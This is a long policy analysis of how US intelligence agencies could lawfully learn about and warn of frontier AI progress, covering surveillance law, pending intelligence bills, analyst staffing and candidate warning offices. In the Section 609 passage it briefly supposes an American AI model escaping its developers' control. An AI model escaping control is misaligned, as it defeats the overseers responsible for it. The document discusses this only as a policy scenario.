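On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. Anyone who judged the company by its public models would have underestimated it. The manuscripts are good evidence of the model's mathematical ability, though proofs that no computer has checked may contain errors. But only people with access to the model could find out when it became this good, or whether it is equally good at AI research.

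Outsiders also learn of incidents late. On 10 September OpenAI notified Australia of an intrusion that had happened in June, at least ten weeks earlier. OpenAI may not have discovered the intrusion immediately, so the gap doesn't prove that it delayed reporting. But a government that depends on a company's notice can't respond until the company has found the problem and decided to report it.

### Why the rules are strict

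In December 1974, The New York Times reported that the CIA had spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. A Senate committee led by Frank Church then investigated the intelligence agencies. It found that the CIA had opened nearly 250,000 letters, and that the FBI had tried to destroy Martin Luther King's reputation. It also found that three telegraph companies had secretly given the NSA copies of millions of private telegrams.

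The CIA began by asking whether hostile foreign governments were behind the protests. It found no significant foreign influence, but it carried on and built an index of about 300,000 names. The telegraph companies are the closer parallel to AI companies. They cooperated willingly, but their customers had not consented. An AI company also holds its customers' private conversations, so its own consent to share information doesn't settle whether the sharing is acceptable.

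Congress responded by creating permanent intelligence committees and, in 1978, passing the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Three presidents issued orders restricting the agencies. The last, Ronald Reagan's Executive Order 12333 of 1981, has been amended but is still the main rulebook.

### What stops an agency from spying on OpenAI

An agency that wanted to spy on OpenAI would run into four obstacles:

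1. OpenAI is a "US person". The standard definition, which appears in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), covers citizens, permanent residents and groups made up mostly of them. It also covers any corporation incorporated in the United States, unless a foreign government directs and controls it. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies.
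2. OpenAI's research isn't foreign intelligence, which the order defines as information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments, organisations or people. The order also forbids agencies other than the FBI to collect foreign intelligence inside the country for the purpose of learning about the domestic activities of US persons.
3. Guidelines approved by the attorney general limit how each agency may collect, keep and share information about US persons. Agencies must use the least intrusive method that will work. The CIA may not conduct electronic surveillance inside the United States, apart from narrow exceptions such as testing equipment.
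4. To tap a company's communications or secretly search its offices for foreign intelligence, the government generally needs an order from a special court. It must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. A company building AGI for its shareholders is neither.

The definition of a US person includes a Chinese company's Californian subsidiary, unless the Chinese government controls it, but not an American company's British subsidiary.

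A president could rewrite the order, and an attorney general could approve looser guidelines, without a vote in Congress. Neither could set aside the surveillance statute or the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches. The limits on wiretaps and break-ins are therefore harder to loosen than the limits on officers talking to a laboratory's staff.

Much also depends on how government lawyers read the order. If China is trying to steal an American model, an eager official might argue that everything about the model therefore counts as foreign intelligence. Foreign spies are interested in everything at a leading laboratory, so that reading would leave almost nothing there off limits.

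### Protecting a laboratory, and listening to it

Agencies have much more freedom to protect a lab than to spy on it. If the FBI suspects that an engineer is passing secrets to China, it can investigate the engineer. The NSA can intercept foreign hackers' messages and warn the company they plan to attack.

This work can produce evidence about American progress as a by-product. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which a foreign state plans to steal a powerful model from an American developer, and suggests that US intelligence might discover the plan by intercepting the thieves' communications. An analyst would then know that a rival thought the model was worth stealing. The rival could be wrong, but its judgment might rest on a source inside the company, which the analyst could not lawfully have.

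When agencies circulate such a report, they normally replace the company's name with a phrase such as "a US company". A reader who needs the name has to ask for it, which is called unmasking. The Senate bill would write into law the rule that each request must give a factual reason why every recipient needs the name. A warning officer tracking AGI would have a good reason, since "a US company" could be a leading laboratory or a start-up.

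The order also lets agencies collect information with the consent of the person concerned. For decades, CIA officers have interviewed American businesspeople about what they saw abroad. Yet the officers need approvals, which The Cipher Brief criticizes as burdensome, before they can contact experts in American industry. It says many of these constraints are self-imposed and outdated, and recommends regular, mostly unclassified exchanges. If the constraints are self-imposed, the agencies could fix much of the problem without a new law.

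Some caution is still warranted, because a researcher who talks to a CIA officer may reveal an employer's trade secrets without permission, and a company that sells software to the agencies may find it hard to refuse a request. A sensible rule would make it easy to ask an engineer how plausible a Chinese claim is, but harder to ask what the engineer's own company is developing.

### What sections 701 and 308 would change

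Section 701 of the Senate bill would create a three-year pilot program to share intelligence with AI companies. The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center would tell them about foreign efforts to steal from, sabotage or misuse their systems, including through distillation. The companies could use the intelligence only to detect, prevent or reduce such activity. The NSA could not use the program to set standards for AI development.

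Under the bill, vendors and researchers could also tell the government about hostile foreign activity they observe. Anything a company shared would be exempt from public disclosure and keep its trade secret protection. But section 701 gives the agencies no new authority to collect intelligence on US persons. A company might tell the NSA that Chinese hackers had targeted its newest model, which a warning analyst would want to know, but it would not have to say what the model could do.

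The program would cover only developers that serve an intelligence agency or the Defense Department. The text also requires a participant to be "a United States citizen", which is strange wording for companies. It is probably a drafting error, because the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes the program as one for frontier AI developers.

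Section 704, a nearby provision, would have the same NSA center offer companies and academics a test-bed for AI security research, including tests of models before deployment. A laboratory that used it might reveal something about its next model to the NSA, but laboratories wouldn't have to use it.

Under Section 308, the Director of National Intelligence would have "no police, subpoena, or law enforcement powers or internal security functions". Congress placed the same limit on the CIA in 1947. The Director already has no power to subpoena a laboratory's records, so the section would mainly stop anyone from claiming that power later. This matters more now that the Director also leads the White House's Super Intelligence Force. He could still ask a company for its test results but could not order it to hand them over.

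The phrase "internal security functions" is vaguer. Reading a report that a company volunteered would probably not count as an internal security function, but permanently monitoring American laboratories might.

Section 609 has attracted less attention but could matter more for warning. Current law defines national intelligence to include any matter bearing on national or homeland security, and an official could argue that this covers an American model escaping its developers' control. The Senate bill would limit the term to foreign threats. An agency could then warn that China was about to steal a dangerous American model, but it would have trouble justifying a warning that the model was dangerous in itself.

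None of these provisions was law at the end of November 2026. The Senate committee approved the bill in May by 14 votes to 3, according to JNS's *Senate panel advances Intelligence Authorization Act*. The House intelligence committee approved its own version in July. ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* reports that this version would write the NSA center into law and widen information sharing on AI "threats, safety and security". If the final text keeps the word "safety", agencies might have a stronger basis for hearing about accidents as well as foreign attacks.

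Congress often passes the intelligence bill as part of the annual defence bill. It did so for fiscal 2026, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the future of this year's defence bill as uncertain, mainly because of disputes over total spending and military action against Iran. Senator Tim Kaine expects Congress to settle the defence bill at the same time as defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

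If Congress doesn't finish both intelligence bills before the new members take office in January, the bills will lapse and need to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate both AI companies and government surveillance. The chairs may therefore want companies to disclose more information but be reluctant to let intelligence agencies collect it.

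### Reports that go to somebody else

Most of what laboratories tell outsiders goes to bodies that are not responsible for warning the president.

| Route | What it reveals | Must companies take part? | Who receives it | Does it reach anyone charged with warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements | Abilities of major models, some before release | No | Commerce Department | Sometimes, if CAISI shares its results |
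| California's reporting law | Serious incidents, and risks from models used internally | Yes | State emergency office | Only if the state passes it on |
| Outside evaluators | Whatever the company lets them see | No | The evaluator, then the public in part | Only if an analyst reads it |
| Section 701 pilot, if passed | Foreign attacks on AI systems | No | NSA | Yes, but with little about progress |

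In August 2024 CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after public release. This access is the best way to find out what a model can do, because government scientists can run their own tests. But the agreements are voluntary, and a company that kept its best model for its own researchers might never submit it.

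CAISI's results can reach intelligence officers. In November 2024 it set up a task force, which included the NSA, to coordinate testing of AI for national security risks. Coordinating tests is a different job from warning, however, and no one had a formal duty to pass an alarming score beyond the Commerce Department. The Senate bill would also put an intelligence office in that department, but the office's job would be to counter foreign spies, and the bill gives it no stated role in passing on CAISI's findings.

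The federal government could briefly compel companies to share information about AI development. An executive order that President Biden issued in 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, security measures and the results of any safety tests they ran. Wasil and colleagues noted that it did not require developers to run any tests. The order also required owners of large computing clusters to report the clusters' locations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

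States have partly filled the gap. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. California also requires large developers to provide summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. This provision is unusual in directly addressing the gap between internal and public models.

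California's law is less useful for warning than it sounds. It counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical incident only if the theft results in death or injury, so a theft by Chinese spies that hurt no one might go unreported. The reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly handles wildfires, floods and earthquakes. The office may, but need not, share them with the federal government. The Senate bill would also limit the Homeland Security Department's intelligence office to foreign threats, though that office might seem a natural recipient of the reports because it works with states and companies.

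METR and other outside evaluators sometimes see more than any official does. The order allows agencies to collect public information, so an intelligence analyst may read what METR published about Anthropic but would not get the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

Wasil and colleagues propose a more direct route. A civilian body such as the AI Safety Institute would regularly interview researchers at the top three to five developers, perhaps every month. Interviewing ten researchers at each of five companies would mean 50 interviews a month, which a small team could manage. They also propose resident inspectors inside the companies, a hotline for worried employees and an emergency unit that would alert the president's national security advisers. Only the emergency unit would have a clear duty to warn, so without it senior officials might never read the interview findings.

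### Security and civil liberties

The security case for watching laboratories more closely starts from the weakness of voluntary disclosure. A company is least likely to volunteer bad news when the news would hurt it most, for instance by delaying a model that its competitors are about to match. In one scenario that Wasil and colleagues invented to test the government's defences, a laboratory's AI speeds up research tenfold while a few frightened employees don't know whom to call. The scenario isn't evidence of how likely such a crisis is, but the government could give employees a number to call even if it thinks the crisis unlikely.

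This case is stronger because AI research might accelerate sharply inside one company, and a quarterly summary could then arrive after the best time to act. The president would also struggle to judge reports of a Chinese breakthrough if he didn't know that an American company had made the same one months earlier and kept it secret.

People who think AI is dangerous can still object to monitoring on civil-liberties grounds. In the 1960s, agencies used real threats to justify collecting information on people who posed none. An agency inside a laboratory's systems could read people's chatbot conversations about their health, politics or marriage. It would also learn the secrets of companies that the government regulates, buys from and sometimes quarrels with. Apparently because of this danger, section 701 bars the NSA from using the pilot to favour one company over another or excluding a company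 for its political views.

Senator Ron Wyden, who voted against the Senate bill, thinks it weakens the people meant to prevent abuses. He objects in Gorge News Center's *Wyden Votes ‘No’ on Flawed 2027 Intelligence Authorization Act* (2026) that the chief lawyers of the CIA and the ODNI would no longer need Senate confirmation. He also criticises the new office at the Commerce Department and the loss of whistleblower protections that the committee had supported for years. The lawyers matter for AI because they would help decide, in secret, whether a laboratory's work counted as foreign intelligence. Senator Tom Cotton, the committee's chairman, says the bill returns the agencies to their core mission of collecting foreign intelligence. Both men have a point, since the bill narrows what agencies may do at home but also reduces the Senate's say over who interprets those limits.

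The two cases conflict less over reporting than over spying. The government could require every leading laboratory to report its best internal model's abilities, and any serious incident, to a civilian body. It could also require that body to alert the president when a result crossed an agreed threshold. The reports could leave out customers' conversations. A company that lied in its reports would be committing a crime, and the FBI could then ask a judge for an ordinary search warrant.

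Compulsory reports would create a security risk. A file describing the best unreleased model at every American company would be one of the most valuable things a Chinese spy could steal, so the body that held it would need better security than most civilian offices have. It would also need staff who could tell when a laboratory's account of its own model was inconsistent or implausible.

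## Do the agencies have the technical talent?

A civilian body could ask an American laboratory to explain a report it doubted, but an intelligence agency following a Chinese laboratory would have to rely on its own analysts. They would need to judge claims about training, read technical papers in Chinese, design and run tests of AI models, and estimate computing power from partial evidence such as chip deliveries. Few people can do all of this, so an agency would need a team.

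### Checking a training claim

Suppose a Chinese laboratory says that it trained a new model on 2,000 chips in 60 days, for less than $6 million. The president wants to know whether this is true, because if it is, export controls on chips are achieving less than he hoped. According to the laboratory's paper, the model has 600 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

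Engineers use a rule of thumb that training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token. An analyst who found the rule online might calculate:

6 × (6 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 5.4 × 10^25 operations

If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, 2,000 chips can do only about 4 × 10^24 operations in 60 days. The job would have needed about 26,000 chips, so the analyst would report that the laboratory was hiding 24,000 of them.

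The report would be wrong. Many large models use a design called a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the model. If that part has 40 billion parameters, the correct calculation is:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^24 operations

The 2,000 chips could do this in about 52 days, so the claim is plausible. The paper would probably give both parameter counts, but the reader would have to know which one to use.

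The cost is also easy to misread. Running 2,000 chips for 60 days takes 2.88 million chip-hours, or about $5.8 million at $2 an hour, but that covers only the final training run and leaves out salaries, failed experiments and earlier models. An engineer who had worked on large models would see all this in a few minutes, and might then ask whether 400 trillion operations per second was realistic for the chips the laboratory could get. Answering that takes experience running such machines.

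Testing models takes a different kind of experience, because testers who don't know how to make a model perform at its best will underestimate it. Reading Chinese papers requires knowing both the language and the subject, since even the Chinese term for AGI is ambiguous.

### How many specialists do the agencies have?

Outsiders can't tell whether the agencies have enough of these people. The CIA and the NSA keep the size of their workforces secret and don't say how many of their analysts have ever trained or tested an AI model. The Defense Department itself may not know how many such people it has. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that the department had not fully defined or identified its AI workforce.

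The indirect evidence is discouraging. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up, urged the agencies to collect more scientific and technical intelligence. NSCAI's *AI and the Future of National Intelligence* adds that to do so they would need an analytic workforce with much stronger technical skills. In 2025 the CIA's deputy director admitted that the agencies had not followed technology well enough, which suggests that they had been slow to build such a workforce.

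Pay is an obstacle to hiring AI researchers. Most federal salaries are capped at a little under $200,000 a year. Agencies can pay some technical specialists more, but leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much, largely in shares. Some researchers would accept less money out of patriotism or curiosity, but an agency can't count on finding them when it needs them.

Security clearances are another obstacle, because a Top Secret clearance often takes many months. An applicant could keep her job while she waited, but other employers would keep making her offers. NSCAI thought none of its recommendations would work without substantial reform of the clearance process, and it wanted the ODNI to use AI to shorten investigations.

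The clearest staffing figures are for the ODNI, which had about 2,000 employees when President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and little more than half as many by July 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*. More than 500 had left by August 2025, MeriTalk's *Acting DNI Pulte Says ODNI Completes 4th Round of Layoffs* reports. Bill Pulte, a mortgage regulator with no national security experience, became acting director in June 2026 and made further cuts. On 28 July he announced a 30 per cent staff reduction, with a fifth round of dismissals under way, according to DiMolfetta's (2026) *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*.

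These figures overstate the loss to the intelligence community as a whole, because many ODNI staff are on loan from other agencies. *Trump's acting chief of national intelligence fires 6 political appointees* (Lillis, Cohen and Holmes, 2026) reports that Pulte sent 45 of them back to their own agencies in June. An AI specialist who returned to the CIA could still study Chinese models there. The new director, Jay Clayton, has been asking some former staff to come back, according to an NBC News report quoted in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026).

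The losses at the National Intelligence Council are more worrying, because it writes assessments on behalf of all the agencies. The Spokesman-Review reported that about 20 of the council's people had left, including the senior officers for China and Russia. The ODNI's 2025 plan had called for moving expertise on cyber threats, weapons proliferation and biosecurity partly into the council, so some of that expertise may have been lost too. The figures don't show how many of those who left worked on AI.

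The CIA has been shrinking more slowly. Press reports in May 2025 described plans to cut about 1,200 posts over several years, partly by hiring fewer people. Reduced hiring would spare existing staff but make it harder to add skills that few of them have.

A warning team could still be small. Hannas and colleagues wanted about a dozen people for their watchboard. Twelve specialists paid $1 million a year each would cost $12 million, about 2 per cent of the $568 million that the Senate Intelligence Committee's bill would openly authorise for the account that funds the ODNI. The government can afford them, but it would have more trouble getting them security clearances and persuading Congress to pay an analyst more than twice the president's salary.

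### What Congress has proposed

| Proposal | What it would do | Whom it would cover | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrigan amendment to the House defence bill | Set a quota for advanced training and send staff to AI laboratories | Pentagon staff preparing for AGI | House adopted a version in July; no final bill |
| Section 605 of the Senate intelligence bill | Pay for one-year technology fellowships outside government | Two employees a year from each of five agencies | Approved in committee; not law |
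| Funding in the House intelligence bill | Buy more access to frontier models | Intelligence collection and cyber operations | Approved in committee; not law |

The most detailed of these is *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Harrigan, a Republican from North Carolina, offered in June. It covers the Pentagon's AGI preparations, including a cell that would monitor China's progress, but not the CIA's workforce. It would require at least half of the technical staff to have graduate-level education in AI, machine learning, computer science or a closely related field, or equivalent professional experience.

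This quota is weaker than it sounds, because a master's degree in computer science would count even if its holder had specialised in databases, and the Pentagon could meet the quota by calling fewer of its staff technical. The amendment would also require minimum standards in subjects such as neural network design and computing infrastructure, which could do more good than the quota if the Pentagon wrote them well. Asking applicants to check a real claim about AI training would be a better test than requiring a degree.

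Staff would also spend at least 90 days at a time in leading AI laboratories and companies. That is long enough to learn how engineers plan a training run, but this knowledge would go out of date as quickly as estimates of a laboratory's progress. Staff would also learn company secrets, so the program would need rules about what they could report to keep it from becoming a way of monitoring American laboratories.

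The amendment's most useful requirement may be an annual report to the defence committees in Congress on how many posts the Pentagon had filled, how many people had left, how long they stayed and how their pay compared with industry's. The report would show whether the other measures were working, but it might not become public.

It is unclear how much of this survived. The House adopted a Harrigan amendment by voice vote in July. *H.R. 8800*, the House Republican Cloakroom's list of amendments to the defence bill, summarises it in one line, which mentions tracking Chinese AI and preparing to counter it, but not staffing. The House then passed the bill, according to the House Republican Conference's *House Republicans Pass FY2027 NDAA to Rebuild America's Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). As of mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final version, according to Legal 500.

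The fellowships in section 605 would be slower to help. The CIA, the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the two agencies responsible for spy satellites and their images would send a total of ten people a year. Each fellow would then owe the government two years of service. Any organisation with experience in cutting-edge technology could host them, so some fellows would probably study subjects other than AI. If a third of them went to AI companies, it would take nearly four years to train a dozen, and by then some of the first would be free to leave.

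The same bill would close the Foreign Languages Program, which supports the study of languages critical to the agencies. Individual agencies could still teach Chinese, but closing the program is an odd way to save money when the government needs more people who can read Chinese research.

ExecutiveGov describes the House's funding for frontier models as a significant increase, intended for intelligence collection and cyber operations. Warning analysts would benefit only if their agencies shared the models with them.

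### Borrowing experts

Agencies would need fewer experts of their own if they could borrow some from elsewhere. CAISI already tests Chinese models, and scientists at the national laboratories have decades of experience with very large computers. Contractors can supply engineers. An agency could also arrange clearances for professors or former AI company staff and consult them as needed, much as the government has consulted the JASON group of academic scientists since 1960. This is probably the quickest way to get good technical answers, and outside experts keep their knowledge current through their normal work.

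But good advice does little for an agency that can't recognise it, as happened with the Energy Department's doubts about Iraq's aluminium tubes. An agency needs at least a few specialists on its permanent staff who know what to ask and can tell why two experts disagree.

Congress may also make the national laboratories less open to foreign researchers. The House adopted an amendment to the defence bill that would keep visitors from certain countries out of the laboratories' non-public areas. The House intelligence bill would deny the laboratories intelligence funding unless they restricted access for nationals of such countries. The defence amendment exempts permanent residents and authorised laboratory staff, so it would mostly affect short-term visitors. That is a reasonable precaution against spying, though the laboratories would lose some contact with people who know Chinese research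 at first hand.

The people who know most about training frontier models usually work for a competitor of the laboratory being assessed. An OpenAI engineer advising an agency might exaggerate a Chinese company's progress because fear of China helps American companies win government support, or play it down to reassure investors. Because the bias could run either way, the agency couldn't correct for it by always adjusting in the same direction. The engineer might also see secret intelligence that would help OpenAI against its rivals. Federal employees generally can't work on matters that affect their own finances, so a researcher who joined the government might have to sell shares that an informal adviser could keep.

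An agency can reduce the problem by asking narrow questions, such as whether 2,000 chips could complete a training run in 60 days. Another engineer can check the answer, which isn't possible with an opinion about how close China is to AGI. The agency could put the same question separately to engineers from two competing companies, then ask scientists with no stake in either to review the answers. Its own analysts should make the overall judgement.

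### How far can AI tools replace scarce analysts?

AI tools already make up for part of the shortage, mainly by helping analysts read. The CIA's deputy director told The Washington Times in 2025 that AI was helping analysts digest large volumes of information and speeding up translation, and that the agency was bringing AI models onto its classified systems. Software could also pick out changes in satellite pictures like those that went unexamined before India's 1998 tests.

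A generalist could also give the Chinese laboratory's training claim to a good AI model. The model's answer would probably include the correct arithmetic and the fact that only 40 billion of the parameters mattered for the calculation. This removes much of the generalist's disadvantage on questions that published papers can answer. The model helps less with unpublished training methods, which its training data is unlikely to cover. A generalist may also fail to notice when a fluent answer is wrong.

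AI can write and run tests too, but somebody still has to decide whether a test measures an ability that matters to the president.

An agency could test at little expense how much AI tools help. It could collect old claims about AI training that later proved true or false, then have generalists with the tools and specialists without them judge whether each claim was true. If the generalists did nearly as well, the agency could leave published claims to them and assign its few specialists to stolen code and unreleased models.

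## Which US agency should own the warning?

Several agencies could notice that a Chinese laboratory was close to AGI, but none has a clear public duty to tell the president. The warning's owner would be a named office that keeps the list of indicators, tells collectors what information is missing, writes the estimate and makes sure the president has understood it. That office would have to answer for a missed warning, even if some of the specialists and spies worked for other agencies.

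The office would need five things:

1. **Access to all sources.** It must see intercepted messages, satellite images and spies' reports as well as public test results.
2. **Technical skill.** Its staff must be able to tell a real advance from an inflated score.
3. **Lawful contact with American laboratories.** It must be able to ask their engineers what is possible, within the limits on domestic collection.
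4. **Independence from policy.** It should have no stake in whether China turns out to be ahead or behind.
5. **A direct line to the president.** Nobody with a reason to soften or delay the warning should stand in between.

An office that lacks technical expertise or intelligence can get it from other agencies. For example, CAISI can lend a scientist for a year, and the NSA can share its intercepts. But other agencies can't make an office independent if its head wants a particular answer. Independence and access to the president should therefore count most in choosing which office owns the warning, provided that the office has a few specialists who know whom to ask for help.

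### Six candidates

| Candidate | All sources | Technical skill | Contact with US laboratories | Independence | Line to the president |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODNI and its National Intelligence Council | Yes | Little of its own | Voluntary | Good on paper, doubtful now | Direct, through the Director |
| CIA | Yes | Some, but the amount is secret | Voluntary, with burdensome approvals | Good, except where it runs operations | Direct, through its director |
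| NSA's AI Security Center | Mostly intercepts | Strong on security | Regular, to protect them | Part of the Pentagon | Through the defence secretary or the Director |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Yes | Strongest on weapons | Limited | Part of the Pentagon | Through the defence secretary |
| Energy Department | Partial | Strong, in the national laboratories | Regular, on research | Has its own AI projects | Through the energy secretary |
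| CAISI | Little secret material | Strong on testing models | The best of the six | Commerce also promotes American AI | None of its own |

The National Intelligence Council's current work is the closest to this job, because it writes National Intelligence Estimates on behalf of all the agencies. It has no spies or satellites of its own, so it has less reason to favour one kind of evidence than the agencies that collect intelligence. It also records dissents, as it did over Iraq in 2002.

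The National Intelligence Council's weakness is that it works for the Director of National Intelligence. In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director, dismissed the council's acting chairman and his deputy. The council had recently concluded that Venezuela's government was probably not directing a criminal gang, which undercut the administration's legal case for deporting alleged members. Gabbard's office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence, while critics thought she was punishing an unwelcome finding. Whatever her motive, an analyst about to contradict the president on China would probably remember the dismissals.

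The CIA is not part of any policy department, and its analysts work alongside the officers who run its spies. That closeness can make the analysts too confident in their own agency's view, as it did with Iraq's aluminium tubes. They would also have a conflict of interest if the president ordered sabotage of a Chinese AGI project, because the CIA would probably carry it out and they would then have to report whether it had worked.

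The NSA opened its AI Security Center in 2023 to protect AI systems from foreign hackers, so its staff know AI companies' security teams. But the NSA mainly supplies intercepts that others combine with different evidence. The Senate Intelligence Committee says Section 501 of the Senate's intelligence bill would permit the NSA's director to "correlate, evaluate, and disseminate" intelligence related to national security. This might let the agency write broader assessments, but companies talk to the center because it helps to protect them, and they would probably say less if it also reported on their progress.

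The Defense Intelligence Agency is well placed to judge whether China's army could use a new AI system. It is less suited to following a civilian company that might reach AGI with no military involvement. Its superiors at the Pentagon also have budgets that grow when threats grow.

The Energy Department has the best record of using scientists to analyze secret intelligence. Its weapons laboratories have studied foreign nuclear weapons for decades, and its experts were right about Iraq's aluminum tubes. But it would need far more people who study Chinese software companies, and it works with American AI companies on its own research.

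CAISI knows the most about what models can do, but it is not an intelligence agency. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, points out that CAISI also has no statute authorising it, so a future administration could easily change its mission. The institute wants Congress to give both CAISI and the State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats a legal basis and more money, as centres of "strategic AI foresight".

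Its main example is the current electricity shortage, which it argues a few analysts could have predicted years ago by extrapolating the growth of computing power. This is a good argument for a small office that follows public trends, but the same method would not find a laboratory that was hiding its best model. CAISI should supply evidence to whichever agency owns the warning rather than own it. Section 609 of the Senate bill would help by making clear that the Director can share intelligence with other federal agencies, including those outside the intelligence community.

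Intelligence agencies have sought a greater role in evaluating advanced models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. They have a fair case for testing the models' cyber skills on classified networks. But if they took over all the testing, CAISI might lose the scientists and company contacts that make it useful.

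### Who has the task now?

President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, set out the clearest division of labour. It made CAISI, under its earlier name, the government's main contact for testing companies' models. It gave the NSA a role in classified tests of cyber risk and the Energy Department a role in tests of nuclear risk. It also called for a review of intelligence priorities, aimed more at identifying foreign threats to American AI than at measuring Chinese models.

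The Biden memorandum is no longer in force as a presidential instruction. Trump signed a replacement, NSPM-11, on 5 June 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls the Biden memorandum outdated and says that NSPM-11 rescinds it. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from cautious governance to fast adoption, with deadlines for the defence secretary, the Director of National Intelligence, the NSA and the government's budget and personnel offices.

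Most of the directives listed in Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* concern the government's own use of AI, such as buying models faster and finding secure computers to run them on. One, a reserve of outside experts whom national security agencies could call on, would be useful for warning. The experts might give an agency quick advice on a Chinese training claim, but somebody would still have to be responsible for asking them.

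CAISI's position has become less secure. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is addressed to 15 senior officials, including the heads of the CIA and the Energy Department, but not to the commerce secretary, who oversees CAISI. CAISI has kept its role with the companies because the Commerce Department gave it much the same job when it renamed the institute in June 2025.

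The public instruction closest to AGI warning is in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. It calls for the intelligence community, the Energy Department, CAISI and two White House offices to work together on intelligence about foreign frontier AI projects that may affect national security, but it puts none of them in charge. If all five missed a Chinese breakthrough, each could reasonably say it had expected another to catch it.

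Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) cautioned when the plan came out that it contained only proposals. The plan was more specific about testing, which CAISI was to lead for American frontier models because, as CSET explains, the risks in those models are a preview of what adversaries will have later. If so, CAISI's tests of an unreleased American model also provide an early estimate of what a Chinese model might do several months afterward.

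An executive order of 2 June 2026 added another source of information. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and a voluntary arrangement under which companies show the government powerful models before release. Officials could learn about an American advance earlier this way, but only if the company agreed, and they would learn mostly about the model's hacking abilities.

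Congress gave the Pentagon a firmer duty in the defence bill for fiscal 2026, ordering it to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. According to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would lead the committee, and its members would include the armed services' second-ranking officers and several under secretaries. The committee must study adversaries' work on advanced AI, including any pursuit of AGI, and develop ways to defend against it.

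The committee is better suited to receiving warnings than to producing them. Its members can get a warning taken seriously because they run the armed forces, but that also leaves them with other work to do. The committee has to meet at least once every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*. A laboratory could make a great deal of progress between quarterly meetings.

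### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force and chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. Clayton had held the intelligence post for two months. Before that he was the top federal prosecutor in Manhattan and had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. This gives it the direct access to the president that a warning office needs.

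Its three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government. None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department.

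At its first meeting, on 15 October, the group agreed on a study of AI risks led by Sacks and set up three committees. Michael leads the committee on reporting and response, Kupor critical infrastructure, and Ferguson law enforcement. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* says that Michael's work includes ways for laboratories to give the government "early warnings" of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, in which users get around a model's safeguards. These warnings would be useful, but the president would learn from them that something had gone wrong at an American company, not that a rival was close to AGI.

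The group has 120 days to report. The White House said the 120 days formally began at the October meeting, which would make the report due on 12 February 2027. Counting from Trump's announcement, it would be due on 1 February. Hindustan Times lists the group's subjects as AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. China's progress toward AGI is not on that list, though it could come up under AI risks.

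The Pentagon's steering committee is due to report at almost the same time. Michael's post also gives him a seat on that committee, so he could make sure its findings about Chinese AI reached Clayton's group. Otherwise Congress might receive an assessment of foreign AGI while the president received a separate one about risks at home.

The Justice Department has since set up its own task force, announced on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes it as the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group. The task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, including cases of misuse by foreign states. This could help the government act quickly against thieves. It could also make companies less frank, because a laboratory might fear that prosecutors would hear of any dangerous accident it admitted to Clayton's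 group.

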